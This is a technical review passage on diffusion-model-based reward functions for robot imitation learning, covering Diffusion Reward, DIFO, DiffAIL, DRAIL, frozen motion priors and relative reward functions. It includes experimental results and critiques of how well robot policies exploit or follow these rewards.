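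### Results in simulation and on a real robot

Huang and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks from MetaWorld and three from Adroit. In the Adroit tasks, a simulated hand with many joints opens a door, hammers a nail or turns a pen. They used 20 expert videos for each MetaWorld task and 50 for each Adroit task. Diffusion Reward improved on the best baseline by 38 per cent on MetaWorld and 35 per cent on Adroit.

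Every baseline also received the true sparse reward. VIPER did worse than AMP, and worse than the novelty bonus with no learned reward. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the scale of the log-likelihood, which can outweigh the novelty bonus. This is plausible because the log-likelihood can range from nearly zero to several hundred below zero. A standardised version of VIPER did better, but not as well as Diffusion Reward.

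They also applied the reward, without retraining, to five MetaWorld tasks that were missing from the expert videos, and it clearly outperformed the baselines. Three further tasks gave similar results overall. On recordings from 15 unseen tasks, the reward still tended to be higher for better behaviour, but the gaps were smaller than on familiar tasks.

In tests on real robots, the reward was higher for ten human-operated recordings of a robot picking up a bowl than for ten random ones, but the model had trained on the ten human-operated recordings. In a more informative test, Huang and colleagues used the reward to label a fixed set of recordings of a robot pressing a button, then trained a policy on them. The policy could press the button in a new position, and it succeeded more often than one trained with VIPER's labels. Because this policy learned from fixed recordings, it had little opportunity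 to find new situations in which the reward was wrong.

### Which part of the method does the work?

The comparison with the novelty bonus alone best isolates the effect of the entropy term, because it amounts to setting α to 1. It shows that the entropy term helps an agent that also receives the true reward, but not that the term can define the task. When Huang and colleagues removed the true reward, performance fell sharply, though less so on the door task, where finding something new and opening the door are partly the same thing.

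*TeViR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a rival reward, reports a similar test on eight MetaWorld tasks. Without the true reward, policies trained on VIPER or Diffusion Reward still failed most of the tasks after two million steps. On one task, closing a door, the policy trained on Diffusion Reward learned the behaviour and then lost it. Chen and colleagues argue that both rewards score only the next frame and so give little guidance towards a distant goal. When the true reward was added back, the policy trained with Diffusion Reward learned harder tasks, such as opening a door, but slowly.

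Huang and colleagues also tested likelihood and entropy with both a transformer and a diffusion model on two Adroit tasks, to separate the effect of the model from that of the quantity used as the reward. The diffusion model worked better than the transformer, and entropy worked better than likelihood. Likelihood dropped sharply for expert videos that the model had not seen, while entropy stayed close to its value for familiar ones.

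About 10 denoising steps worked best in a range from 2 to 20. One or two frames of history were enough, and four or eight did slightly worse, perhaps because the model overfitted to the expert's exact movements. An α near 0.95 worked best. Larger values came close to pure novelty-seeking, and the agent got stuck with much smaller ones.

More surprisingly, removing the random noise from the sampling process hurt performance. Huang and colleagues conclude that a randomly varying reward helps the agent explore. Their explanation fits the finding that averaging four samples, which also makes the reward less random, slowed learning partway through. But removing the noise also affects the entropy estimate. Entropy is an average over possible next frames, and a model that always generates the same frame from the same history no longer samples from that distribution. The poorer result could come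 from the loss of randomness, from a worse estimate of entropy, or from both.

### A reward that depends on the history

Likelihood and entropy are closely related. If the agent's next frame were drawn at random from the model's predictions, VIPER's average reward would equal −H(c). The two can differ when the agent's frames follow a different distribution.

In the earlier example, the expert passes a vase on the left 80 per cent of the time. VIPER's reward is higher for going left, but the negative entropy is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50 whichever way the agent goes. Rewarding negative entropy therefore removes the unwanted preference for the expert's usual side. But it also removes any immediate penalty for knocking the vase over, because the reward for that step depends only on earlier frames.

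An action's consequences affect later rewards because the new frame becomes part of the history used for the next prediction. If the broken vase makes the model's predictions more varied, the agent loses reward from then on. If the model confidently predicts that the pieces will lie still, the agent may lose nothing. The agent also has a reason to avoid places where experts make different choices, because predictions vary there even if every choice is good. Escontrela and colleagues similarly warn that when the environment or the demonstrator is unpredictable, an agent trained with VIPER may come to favour states with little uncertainty over states that serve the task.

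Tests on shuffled videos suggest that the entropy reward contains little information about the order of events. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, which introduces a competing reward, DiTaR, reports that locally shuffling the frames of expert MetaWorld videos lowered VIPER's reward by 10.2 per cent and Diffusion Reward by 0.6 per cent. Shuffling larger chunks lowered VIPER's reward by 9.3 per cent and raised Diffusion Reward by 0.5 per cent.

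### Would a static scene score well?

None of these studies reports that a policy trained on Diffusion Reward learned to stand still, so what follows is mostly inference from the formula.

If nothing has moved in the last two frames, and the expert videos contain similar pauses, the model should predict that nothing will move in the next frame. Its samples will be nearly identical, so the entropy will be low and the reward high. With only two frames of history, a short pause looks the same as a robot that has been stuck for a minute. Standardising does not help, because the reward keeps rising as behaviour becomes more predictable than the expert's, so a motionless robot could in principle earn more per step than the expert. This would be less likely in a position that experts only move through, since two identical frames there would be unfamiliar and the predictions might vary more.

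The DiTaR study comes closest to testing directly whether these rewards favour stillness. It duplicated frames in 16 expert episodes from each of two sets of real robot recordings, adding moments in which nothing happens. VIPER's reward rose by 7.0 per cent on one set and 5.3 per cent on the other, and Diffusion Reward's rose by 0.9 and 6.8 per cent. Both methods therefore seem to reward stillness, although a few repeated frames are a much milder case than a policy that has stopped working on the task.

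The full method discourages standing still in two ways. Its novelty bonus, which has 19 times the weight of the entropy term, fades in a scene that never changes, and the true reward is given only on success. The policy that learned to close a door and then stopped doing so was trained without the true reward. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the entropy reward is unstable by itself, but they did not report what the policy did instead.

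### Later tests by other groups

The DiTaR study also retrained policies with both rewards, using the released code, on 12 MetaWorld tasks and four from ManiSkill, another set of simulated robot tasks. Every agent received the true sparse reward and a novelty bonus. The final success rates, in per cent, were:

| Reward | MetaWorld | ManiSkill |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward and novelty bonus only | 56.8 | 74.6 |
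| With VIPER added | 39.9 | 40.9 |
| With Diffusion Reward added | 13.1 | 30.8 |

Adding either learned reward made the agents worse, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found for Diffusion Reward. The gap is too large to ignore, even though the comparison comes from a competitor and only two of its 12 MetaWorld tasks, pushing a coffee mug and turning a dial, were among the seven that Huang and colleagues used.

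The learned reward may outweigh the success reward despite its small weight. Ten of the 12 tasks used a weight of 0.05, and episodes lasted 250 steps. An agent whose standardised learned reward stays one standard deviation above average therefore collects 0.05 × 250 = 12.5 over an episode, before discounting, compared with 1 for a single success. It could earn a high return by behaving predictably throughout and never finishing the task. The study does not test this explanation.

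Both rewards are also sensitive to how the scene looks. In the same study, a modest shift in camera position changed them by more than 40 per cent on MetaWorld, even though the robot's behaviour was identical. Heavy changes in lighting changed VIPER's reward by 49.7 per cent and Diffusion Reward by 39.3 per cent.

Yang and colleagues tested VIPER on agents that looked different from the expert. It performed reasonably well when they changed the body's colour from orange to grey, but its performance collapsed when they made the body thicker. Their own method, XIPER, first translates each of the agent's frames into the expert's visual style and then computes the likelihood as VIPER does. XIPER outperformed VIPER and the adversarial methods on most tasks without using any true reward. However, on a pole-balancing task, a modest loss of translation quality made learning fail completely.

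## Denoising error as a reward, frozen or retrained against the agent

Diffusion Reward needs ten denoising passes to rate one step of behaviour, but a simpler method needs only one. It adds noise to the state the agent has just reached, uses a diffusion model trained on expert data to predict that noise, and gives the agent a higher reward when the prediction error is small. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Imitation from Observation*, tried this with a frozen model and found that policies mostly failed to learn from it. Their method, DIFO, keeps retraining the model on the agent's behaviour and worked much better. They attribute the frozen version's failure to policies exploiting the model, but their evidence for this is weaker than it first appears.

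### One denoising pass per step

Take a diffusion model trained on expert transitions, where a transition is a state s and the state s′ that followed it. The agent acts in state s and reaches s′. Computing the reward takes four steps:

1. Draw a noise level t and some noise e.
2. Mix the noise into the new state s′ in the usual proportions for level t, which gives s′_t.
3. Predict the noise from s′_t, t and the clean earlier state s.
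4. Return the squared error with its sign reversed: r = −‖e − e_θ(s′_t, t | s)‖².

A state can be a list of joint angles and object positions, or an image. The expert's actions are not needed.

Huang, Yang and colleagues also considered generating the expert's next state and measuring how far the agent ended up from it. That requires running the full denoising chain at every step and choosing a distance function that suits the domain, while the denoising loss requires neither.

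The random draws make the reward noisy. In DIFO, the standard deviation of the reward for a given transition was about 32 per cent of its mean early in training and 14 per cent at the end. Averaging ten independent draws should reduce these figures to about a third of their size, but the measured values were 25 and 16 per cent, so the draws may not have been fully independent. Policies learned about equally well with one draw or several. DIFO draws t between 250 and 750 out of 1,000, which leaves out the lightest and heaviest noise.

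### Training a discriminator against the agent

DIFO belongs to adversarial imitation learning, which trains a discriminator alongside the policy. D is again the discriminator's probability that a transition came from the expert. In the original method, GAIL, the discriminator trains to maximise

E_expert[ln D] + E_agent[ln(1 − D)]

while the policy trains to produce transitions with a higher D. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DiffAIL*, give the best possible discriminator as

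D* = d_E / (d_E + d_π)

where d_E and d_π measure how often the expert and the agent visit the transition. The rating therefore depends on the agent's habits as well as the expert's. Suppose the expert spends 2 per cent of its time hovering above the bowl, and the agent learns to hover there 60 per cent of the time. A frozen model of the expert would continue to rate hovering as normal. D*, however, falls to 0.02 / 0.62, or about 0.03, so loitering stops paying even though each moment of it looks like something the expert did.

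Researchers turn D into a reward in several ways. *Parallelized and Randomized Adversarial Imitation Learning for Safety-Critical Self-Driving Vehicles* (2021) describes −ln(1 − D), which is always positive, as a survival bonus, and ln D, which is always negative, as a penalty for each step. The choice matters when an episode can end early. At D = 0.5 the first form gives 0.69 per step, so before discounting, an agent that finishes the task in 50 steps collects about 35, while one that takes 200 steps collects about 139. Huang, Yang and colleagues avoid rewarding delay in seven of their eight environments by giving every episode the same length.

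The positive form also gives poor behaviour a positive reward. If a transition is 7.4 times as common for the agent as for the expert, the ideal D is 0.12 and the reward is 0.13. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) argues that GAIL over-rewards near-random behaviour in this way, and links this to GAIL's noisy rewards and unstable training.

### DiffAIL and DRAIL

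GAIL's discriminator is an ordinary network with a single output. DiffAIL replaces it with a diffusion model and sets D = exp(−L), where L is the denoising loss on a state-action pair. Training lowers L on expert data and raises it on the agent's data.

Wang and colleagues tested DiffAIL on four simulated bodies that hop, walk or run, using a single expert recording of 1,000 steps for each. The best returns during training were:

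| Body | Expert | GAIL | DiffAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,402 | 2,916 | 3,382 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,463 | 4,383 | 5,362 |
| Ant | 4,228 | 4,530 | 5,143 |
| Walker2d | 6,717 | 1,943 | 6,292 |

DiffAIL's policies beat the expert on two tasks. A perfect imitator would only have matched the expert, so the policies must have departed from the demonstrations in ways that happened to raise the true reward, but nothing in the method ensures that such departures help.

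In another test, trained discriminators classified the steps of 36 expert recordings held out of training. DiffAIL rated 93 to 99 per cent of the steps as expert-like, compared with 82 to 91 per cent for GAIL. The test included no bad behaviour, so a discriminator that output 0.6 for every step would have scored 100 per cent.

Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning*, object that DiffAIL has a fixed boundary. Since exp(−L) is above one half only when L is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the classifier must call everything below that loss expert and everything above it agent, wherever the two kinds of data actually separate. Their method, DRAIL, gives the diffusion model a label as an extra input and computes the loss twice, once with the expert label (L_E) and once with the agent label (L_A). The discriminator compares the two:

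D = σ(L_A − L_E), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

"Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning" (DRAIL) first considers using a diffusion model to generate the reward itself from noise, which is what Xu and colleagues mean by a diffusion reward model. With 1,000 noise levels, that would take 1,000 network passes per step, or 25 billion over the 25 million steps of the paper's longer experiments, whereas DRAIL needs two passes per step.

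DRAIL's usual reward is ln D − ln(1 − D). Substituting the formula for D gives L_A − L_E, the difference between two denoising losses. Lai, Wang and colleagues introduced σ partly because a reward with an unlimited range can be hard to optimise, but the logarithms cancel σ and leave the range unlimited. σ still matters for training the discriminator.

DRAIL beat DiffAIL on five of six tasks. The gap was largest when the starting and target positions varied more than in the demonstrations. These are the success rates, in per cent, for a robot arm that pushes a block, where 1× means the same variation as the expert data:

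| Method | 1× | 1.25× | 1.5× | 1.75× | 2× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 94.2 | 94.3 | 33.7 | 43.7 | 16.9 |
| DiffAIL | 98.1 | 75.7 | 93.7 | 55.6 | 40.9 |
| DRAIL | 97.9 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 96.2 | 99.1 |

The swings in the first two rows come largely from individual runs that failed outright while others succeeded. DRAIL's success rate also swung on a similar task that involves picking the block up, from 86.9 per cent at 1.5× to 49.9 at 1.75× and 87.2 at 2×.

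### How DIFO works

DIFO uses the same two labels but needs only states, so it can learn from recordings without action labels. L_E and L_A are the denoising losses for s′ given s, under the expert label and the agent label. The discriminator is

D = σ(k(L_A − L_E))

where k sets how sharply D responds to the difference (it is unrelated to the step number k used earlier). If L_E = 0.10, L_A = 0.35 and k = 10, then D = σ(2.5) ≈ 0.92, so the transition looks like the expert's. With k = 1, the same losses would give only 0.56.

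The paper prints the reward as ln(1 − D), which falls as D rises. In the example it equals −2.58, while a transition with the two losses swapped would get −0.08, so a policy trained on the printed formula would learn to avoid expert-like behaviour. The formula would make sense if D were the probability that a transition came from the agent, as it is in some papers. This section uses −ln(1 − D), which rises with D and gives 2.58 and 0.08 for the two transitions. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (Stępień, Kourdis and colleagues, 2025) uses the same form with a DRAIL discriminator.

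Two terms train the diffusion model:

loss = λ_MSE · E_expert[L_E] + λ_BCE · (−E_expert[ln D] − E_agent[ln(1 − D)])

The first term is the ordinary diffusion training loss on expert transitions, which ensures that L_E still reflects how probable a transition is under expert behaviour. The second is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for a two-way classifier. The printed version of this term also differs from the standard form and has no lower bound. λ_MSE is 1, and λ_BCE ranges from 0.001 to 0.1 depending on the task.

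Training then repeats a cycle:

1. The policy acts in the environment and adds its transitions to a store that holds up to a million of them.
2. The diffusion model takes a training step on expert transitions and stored agent transitions.
3. The updated model computes rewards for the agent's transitions.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy on those rewards.

Because the store keeps old transitions, the discriminator can go on training against a trick that the agent has since abandoned.

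The ordinary denoising term uses only expert transitions, so the model learns about the agent's transitions only through the cross-entropy term, which lowers L_A and raises L_E for them. L_A is therefore not a reliable estimate of how probable a transition is under the agent's policy, and D is better understood as a classifier than as a ratio of two likelihoods. Huang, Yang and colleagues tried adding a denoising term for the agent's data, but learning became slower and less stable, and success fell to zero on a task where a simulated hand opens a door. They suggest that the agent's behaviour changes too quickly early in training for the model to keep up.

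DIFO matched or beat the best competing method in all eight test environments, which included two mazes, a walking body, a racing game and several tasks for robot arms and hands. Two of the eight environments used images.

### Did policies exploit the frozen model?

The frozen variant, DIFO-NA, first trains a diffusion model on the expert data and then uses the plain denoising reward from the start of this section. It learned poorly in most environments. The exception was closing a drawer, which had one demonstration of 100 steps and can be done in few ways. Huang, Yang and colleagues conclude that the model has to see the agent's data "to prevent the diffusion model from being exploited by the policy". They had warned that a policy could find states that differ drastically from the expert's but still have a low denoising loss.

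If that happened, the reward would have risen during training while success stayed low. The paper reports success rates and returns but not the reward that DIFO-NA's policies earned, and it doesn't describe any state that a policy exploited. Exploitation is therefore an inference from the poor results.

Other explanations also fit those results. A new policy spends its time in states the model has never trained on, where the error may vary with no useful pattern. The policy would then fail because the reward provided no useful guidance, and it would never have earned a high reward. Or the policy may have found transitions that do resemble the expert's and repeated them without making progress, like the robot that hovers above the bowl. That would be reward hacking, but in states similar to the expert's.

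Comparing the denoising loss on a fully trained DIFO-NA policy's transitions with the loss on held-out expert transitions would separate these cases. A much higher loss for the policy would mean that it never learned to optimise the reward. A loss as low as the expert's, or lower, would point to exploitation, and looking at the states would show which kind.

DIFO and DIFO-NA also differ in how they compute the reward, not only in whether the model is frozen. DIFO uses a classifier with a sensitivity setting, while DIFO-NA uses a raw loss. DIFO-NA had the larger network for most tasks, so it probably did not fail for lack of capacity.

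In a second experiment, Huang, Yang and colleagues set λ_BCE to zero on a maze task and a walking task, which removes the agent's data from training, and the method failed to learn. This does not settle whether the policy exploited the reward. Without that term, the network never trains with the agent label, so if the reward still came from D, it depended on a value of L_A that was close to arbitrary. The method would then fail even without exploitation. Setting the other weight, λ_MSE, to zero made the results only slightly worse.

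So there is good evidence that training on agent data helps, at least when the policy has no other reward to learn from, but it is less clear why. One possible reason, suggested by D*, is that behaviour the agent overuses loses its reward, which would happen even if the model had no errors.

### Learning from fewer demonstrations

DIFO's advantage was clearest when expert data were scarce. In one maze task, where a simulated four-legged body has to walk to a goal, DIFO succeeded about 80 per cent of the time with 200 demonstrations and about 70 per cent with 50. The best competitor at 200 demonstrations, an adversarial method with an ordinary discriminator, fell to 20 per cent with 50. With 25 demonstrations, DIFO also dropped to around 20 per cent, while the others were close to zero.

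Huang, Yang and colleagues suggest that a diffusion discriminator is harder to overfit because it has to predict a whole pattern of noise instead of one number. When they plotted the learned rewards in a toy problem with a one-dimensional state, an ordinary discriminator's reward dropped abruptly outside the expert data. DIFO's declined smoothly, so it could still guide a policy far from the expert data in the right direction. Lai, Wang and colleagues saw the same contrast between GAIL and DRAIL. The diffusion architecture alone is not enough. A variant of DIFO that kept it but was trained only as a classifier, without conditioning on the current state, did no better than ordinary adversarial methods.

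### What retraining costs

Retraining makes the reward depend on a balance between the discriminator and the agent's policy. If the discriminator gets too far ahead, it can label everything the agent does as fake. Escontrela and colleagues suspected this had happened with the adversarial baseline in their VIPER experiments. Lai, Wang and colleagues found DRAIL fairly insensitive to its learning rates on a maze task, but they still adjusted both networks' rates for each noise level because a change in the agent's data could upset the balance. In the DiffAIL experiments, some runs on the walking task collapsed when the diffusion model used only two noise levels.

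Expert data must also be available for every new policy. *FMP* (Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to adversarial rewards for humanoid robots, because the discriminator must be retrained each time with access to the whole motion dataset. DIFO also requires the expert and the agent to have the same kind of state, and poor demonstrations may harm its performance.

The worst drawback of a retrained reward, for anyone judging whether to trust it, may be that it keeps changing. The same transition could earn 2.58 early in training and 0.69 later, with no change in what the robot did. Testing the discriminator at one point is therefore weak evidence of the reward the policy received an hour earlier. The final discriminator also can't simply be reused as the reward for the next project. If training went perfectly, D would be 0.5 for everything the expert and agent do,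 and all of it would earn the same reward. In practice training stops earlier, and the discriminator still scores some behaviour higher than others, but those differences reflect the particular agent it was trained against.

Such checks can give different results for the same reward. Wang and colleagues reported correlations of 97 to 99.6 per cent between DiffAIL's learned return and the true return on their four tasks. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *SD2AIL*, measured DiffAIL again on the same tasks and found 77 to 92 per cent. If the data points come from different stages of training, both returns will tend to rise as the agent improves, so even a strong correlation need not mean that the reward can pick the better of two similar attempts.

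### Later adversarial methods

SD2AIL also uses the diffusion discriminator to generate extra expert data. It keeps a generated transition if D is at least as high as the average for real expert data, then trains on seven synthetic transitions for each real one. The correlation with the true return rose to between 85 and 93 per cent, and the method outperformed DRAIL on all four tasks. However, the discriminator selects its own training examples, so it may reinforce its own mistakes. It is also less clear whether SD2AIL outperforms DiffAIL. On the walking task, its best return with one demonstration was 5,743, which beat the DiffAIL runs of Li, Fang and colleagues but not the 6,292 that Wang and colleagues had originally reported for DiffAIL.

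*Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) builds its discriminator with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that learns to move noise towards data along nearly straight paths.

Stępień and colleagues used DRAIL's discriminator to train a real four-legged robot, Solo12, to walk and to reach for points with a front foot. They judged the motions better than those from an ordinary discriminator, but this was a qualitative impression from watching them.

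Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, used DRAIL to make agents play *Super Mario Bros.* more like people. Agents trained only on a hand-written game reward chose the same action as a human player in 1.5 per cent of recorded situations. Training with DRAIL alone raised this to 39.7 per cent, but those agents were less skilled than the reward-trained ones. When Arimura and colleagues started from the skilled agents and trained on the sum of both rewards, agreement was 32.4 per cent and the agents kept more of their playing style. The imitation reward measured resemblance to human play fairly well, but it was a poor substitute for a reward for winning. Huang, Yang and colleagues worried that DIFO might not combine well with a task reward, but at least in this game, combining DRAIL with one was workable.

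### Frozen rewards for style

While these methods retrain the discriminator, research on humanoid robots and animated characters has returned to frozen models. The generative model's score only measures whether a movement looks natural, and a separate task reward defines success.

Score-Matching Motion Priors (SMP), from 2025, is the closest to DIFO-NA. It trains a diffusion model on recorded motion, freezes it, and measures the denoising loss of the policy's motion at three fixed noise levels. As *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) gives the formula, the reward is

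r = exp(−(κ/3)(u_8 + u_15 + u_22))

where u_t is the loss at noise level t divided by its running average, and κ sets the sharpness. Dividing by the average stops the noise level with the largest errors from dominating. *ExpertGen* (2026), which describes the same technique for robot actions, notes that it needs neither adversarial training nor the original data once the diffusion model is trained.

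The exponential also caps the reward at 1, which limits how much a policy can gain from an unusually low loss. DiffAIL's reward, −ln(1 − exp(−L)), has no upper limit. It is 2.4 at a loss of 0.1 and 4.6 at 0.01, so with a frozen model it would strongly favour anything the network happened to denoise almost perfectly.

FMP, the method of Cheng and colleagues, uses flow matching and turns the error into a motion that an engineer can inspect. It mixes the robot's last 0.2 seconds of motion, x, with noise:

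x_τ = (1 − τ) e + τ x

The frozen model then removes the noise in a few steps, which gives a similar but more natural motion, x̂, and the policy earns more the closer x is to x̂. If the model did this in a single step, the difference would be

x̂ − x = (1 − τ)(v − (x − e))

where v is the model's prediction of x − e. That is the model's ordinary prediction error multiplied by a constant, so a one-step version would be a denoising-error reward in another form. FMP keeps e fixed within an episode, which removes the step-to-step randomness of DIFO's reward. It also divides the error by a running average, then fixes that average after an initial phase. Without this, the reward would drift as the policy improved, even though the model itself was frozen.

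One frozen model served several tasks, and the trained policies ran on a real Unitree G1 humanoid without further tuning. In tennis, a policy learned both forehand and backhand strokes when the model also received the target and the time to contact. It did not learn the full set of strokes from the task reward alone or with a model that lacked this information. Cheng and colleagues point out that naturalness is not enough here, because a well-formed swing at the wrong moment looks natural but does not send the ball to its target.

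These results make it hard to attribute DIFO-NA's failure to freezing alone. But they do not show that a frozen denoising error can replace a task reward, because in FMP the policy still had to return the ball to receive the reward based on that error.

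## Rewards from the difference between two diffusion predictions

Nuti and colleagues build a reward function by comparing a model of expert behaviour with a model of ordinary behaviour. This comparison keeps movements from scoring highly just because they are common.

### Classifier guidance in reverse

Their method starts from classifier guidance, a way of steering a diffusion model. Suppose a model generates trajectories x, and someone wants only those with a property y, such as reaching a goal. Bayes's rule makes p(x_t | y) proportional to p(x_t) · p(y | x_t). Taking the logarithm and then the gradient with respect to x_t gives

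∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t)

The first term on the right is the score, which the diffusion model already estimates. The second comes from a separate classifier that predicts whether a noised sample has the property. At each denoising step, the sampler adds this second gradient, multiplied by a guidance scale ω, to move the sample towards the property. Planners such as Diffuser replace the classifier with a reward function, so the diffusion model generates plausible trajectories and the reward function steers them towards higher reward.

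Nuti and colleagues take the result of guidance as given and look for the reward. They have a base model with score S_B, trained on ordinary behaviour, and an expert model with score S_E. The relative reward function ρ is the function that would turn the first model into the second through guidance:

∇ρ(x, t) = S_E(x, t) − S_B(x, t)

Nuti and colleagues write the probability that behaviour is optimal at each step as exp(−r), rather than the usual exp(R), so a lower r means better behaviour. But ρ is the log-probability of optimality itself, so a high ρ means good behaviour under either convention.

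### When the function exists

Nuti and colleagues consider a base model and an expert model that start from the same noise and draw the same fresh noise at every denoising step. They prove that, if the models are smooth enough, the only correction to the base model's steps that makes it follow the expert's path exactly is the difference between the two models' steps. Following the same path is a stronger requirement than producing the same finished samples.

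The theorem settles what the gradient of ρ should be, but not whether any function has that gradient. With perfect models one does, because each score is the gradient of a log-density, and so

ρ(x, t) = log p_E(x_t) − log p_B(x_t) + C

where C is an arbitrary constant at each noise level. The relative reward is therefore the log of a density ratio, which measures how much more common something is among experts than in general. In the earlier bowl example, where likelihood alone favoured waiting, the density ratio puts lowering the bowl ahead by ln 10, or about 2.3.

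The constant does not affect guidance, which uses only the gradient, but in reinforcement learning it can act as a survival bonus or a penalty for each step.

### Why trained networks need a repair

A real diffusion network outputs one number for each dimension of x, and these numbers need not be the slopes of a single surface. Suppose that the output at each point (u, v) is (−v, u). Drawn as arrows, these outputs circle the origin. Following them once around a circle of radius 1 gives a total climb of 2π, or about 6.3, but returns to the starting point, so no surface can have these slopes. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, describe the result as cyclic preferences, in which action A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

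Errors in either model can add a swirl of this kind to S_E − S_B. Nuti and colleagues remove it with a projection, which replaces S_E − S_B with the closest field that is a gradient or a limit of gradients. They measure closeness by the squared error integrated over the whole space. They prove that there is exactly one closest field at each noise level, provided that the squared size of S_E − S_B has a finite integral.

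In practice a neural network ρ_θ learns to approximate this field by minimising

loss = E‖∇ρ_θ(x_t, t) − (S_E(x_t, t) − S_B(x_t, t))‖²

Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a trajectory from the data and add noise at a random level.
2. Run both frozen diffusion models on it and subtract their scores.
3. Compute the gradient of ρ_θ with respect to its input.
4. Adjust θ to bring this gradient closer to the difference.

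Training needs no simulator or policy. To get a reward for single steps, Nuti and colleagues define ρ_θ as the average of a smaller network's outputs over all state-action pairs in the trajectory. The single-step reward r_k is the smaller network's output at noise level zero.

The loss counts errors only where noised data fall, whereas the projection counts them equally everywhere. Far from the data, the learned reward is therefore just the network's extrapolation.

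The experiments replaced each score with the model's estimate of the next, slightly cleaner sample, which worked a little better. The printed formula for this subtracts the expert's estimate from the base model's. Because the estimate increases with the score, a reimplementation that followed this order would train the network on the negative of the reward. The version for image models subtracts in the right order.

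### Two Gaussians, and a reward with no maximum

Let the base data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1), and let the expert data follow N(2, 1). The scores of the clean data are

S_B(x) = −x and S_E(x) = −(x − 2) = 2 − x

The difference is 2 at every x, so ρ(x) = 2x + C. The log density ratio gives the same answer:

log p_E(x) − log p_B(x) = −(x − 2)²/2 + x²/2 = 2x − 2

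With C = −2, the reward is −2 at the base mean, 0 halfway between the two means and 2 at the expert mean.

Combined with the base model, this reward recovers the expert exactly. Guidance with ω = 1 adds 2 to the base score, giving −x + 2, which is the expert's score. Equivalently, multiplying the base density by e^ρ and rescaling gives the expert density. A policy trained to maximise the reward minus its KL divergence from the base reaches the same result. If the policy produces samples from N(m, 1), its average reward is 2m − 2 and its KL divergence from the base is m²/2, so the difference is highest at m = 2, the expert mean.

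Without the base model, the reward has no maximum, so an agent that maximises 2x − 2 will push x as high as it can. At x = 10 it earns 18, compared with an average of 2 for the expert, although 10 lies eight standard deviations above the expert mean. The expert density there is about 5 × 10^−15, and the reward is high only because the base density is about 66 million times lower. Neither model has any data near 10, so with trained networks even the value of 18 would be a guess.

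Both scores are exact in this example, so better training would not help. A density ratio doesn't measure whether something is plausible. Guidance can overshoot too, since ω = 3 would produce N(6, 1). *Maximize Your Diffusion* (2025) has a toy case in which the highest reward lies outside the data, and a constraint during fine-tuning keeps the diffusion model close to where it started.

*Reward Score Matching* (2026) uses a similar calculation in the other direction to check methods for fine-tuning diffusion models. It starts with three equal Gaussian clusters and a reward that rises steadily to the right. Reweighting by the reward again gives three clusters, and the exact difference between the scores of the original and reweighted distributions is the correct answer against which the methods are checked. Each cluster moves only half a unit to the right, but the right-hand one grows from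 33 to 79 per cent of the total.

With noise, the expert distribution in the two-Gaussian example becomes N(2 sqrt(a_t), 1), and the difference between the scores shrinks to 2 sqrt(a_t). Many guidance methods approximate the reward's effect at noisy steps by applying the reward to the average clean sample that the model predicts. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) points out that this introduces a bias known as the Jensen gap. The approximation gives the right slope in the Gaussian example because the reward is linear, but it generally won't for a curved reward. The relative reward avoids this approximation because it is trained on the difference between the scores at every noise level.

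### Mazes, running robots and unsafe images

Nuti and colleagues first tested the method in Maze2D, where an agent controls the acceleration of a ball in a maze. For each of four layouts, they trained a base model on trips between random points and eight expert models on trips to one fixed goal each. They fitted a reward for each of the 32 expert models with five random seeds. After light smoothing, the reward peaked within one grid cell of the true goal in 78 per cent of cases. A simple classifier that saw only the predicted reward told expert trajectories from base ones with 65 to 97 per cent accuracy (median 84), where guessing would give 50. In a smaller test with only 10,000 recorded steps instead of 10 million, the peak was still right 75 per cent of the time.

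They also trained new policies from scratch on the extracted reward. Based on the Gaussian example, we would expect this to cause trouble. In the two simpler mazes, these policies earned 82 and 78 per cent as much true reward as policies trained on the true reward, and in the two larger ones they earned 65 and 69 per cent as much. So maximising the extracted reward alone worked fairly well here. The maze walls probably helped, because the ball cannot leave the maze and the base model's random trips cover most of it, so the agent can hardly get far from the data.

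The next test used three simulated bodies that run or hop. The base models trained on poor recordings and the expert models on good ones, and the learned reward then steered the base model through classifier guidance. A discriminator with the same architecture, trained to tell the two sets of recordings apart, served as the comparison:

| Body | No steering | Discriminator | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
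| HalfCheetah | 30.38 | 30.41 | 31.65 |
| Hopper | 24.67 | 25.12 | 27.04 |
| Walker2d | 28.20 | 27.98 | 38.40 |
| Mean | 27.75 | 27.84 | 32.36 |

Most of the gain comes from Walker2d. If these are the benchmark's usual normalised scores, where 100 is expert level, steering closed only a small part of the gap to expert performance. The scores also depended on the settings, and the worst ones tried for Hopper brought its score down to 19.65. When the same rewards steered a better base model that was not used to train them, the mean rose from 71.44 to 78.78, while steering with the discriminator raised it to 75.65.

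Nuti and colleagues' method seems likely to outperform the discriminator because it trains the slope directly, and guidance uses only the slope, though they did not test this explanation. A perfect discriminator would contain the same information, since with equal amounts of data its log-odds, ln(D / (1 − D)), are the log density ratio. But a discriminator learns only to label trajectories correctly. If the two sets are easy to separate, it can be nearly certain about both and have an almost useless slope in between.

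Steering also says little about what happens when a policy maximises the reward freely, since the base model still generates every trajectory.

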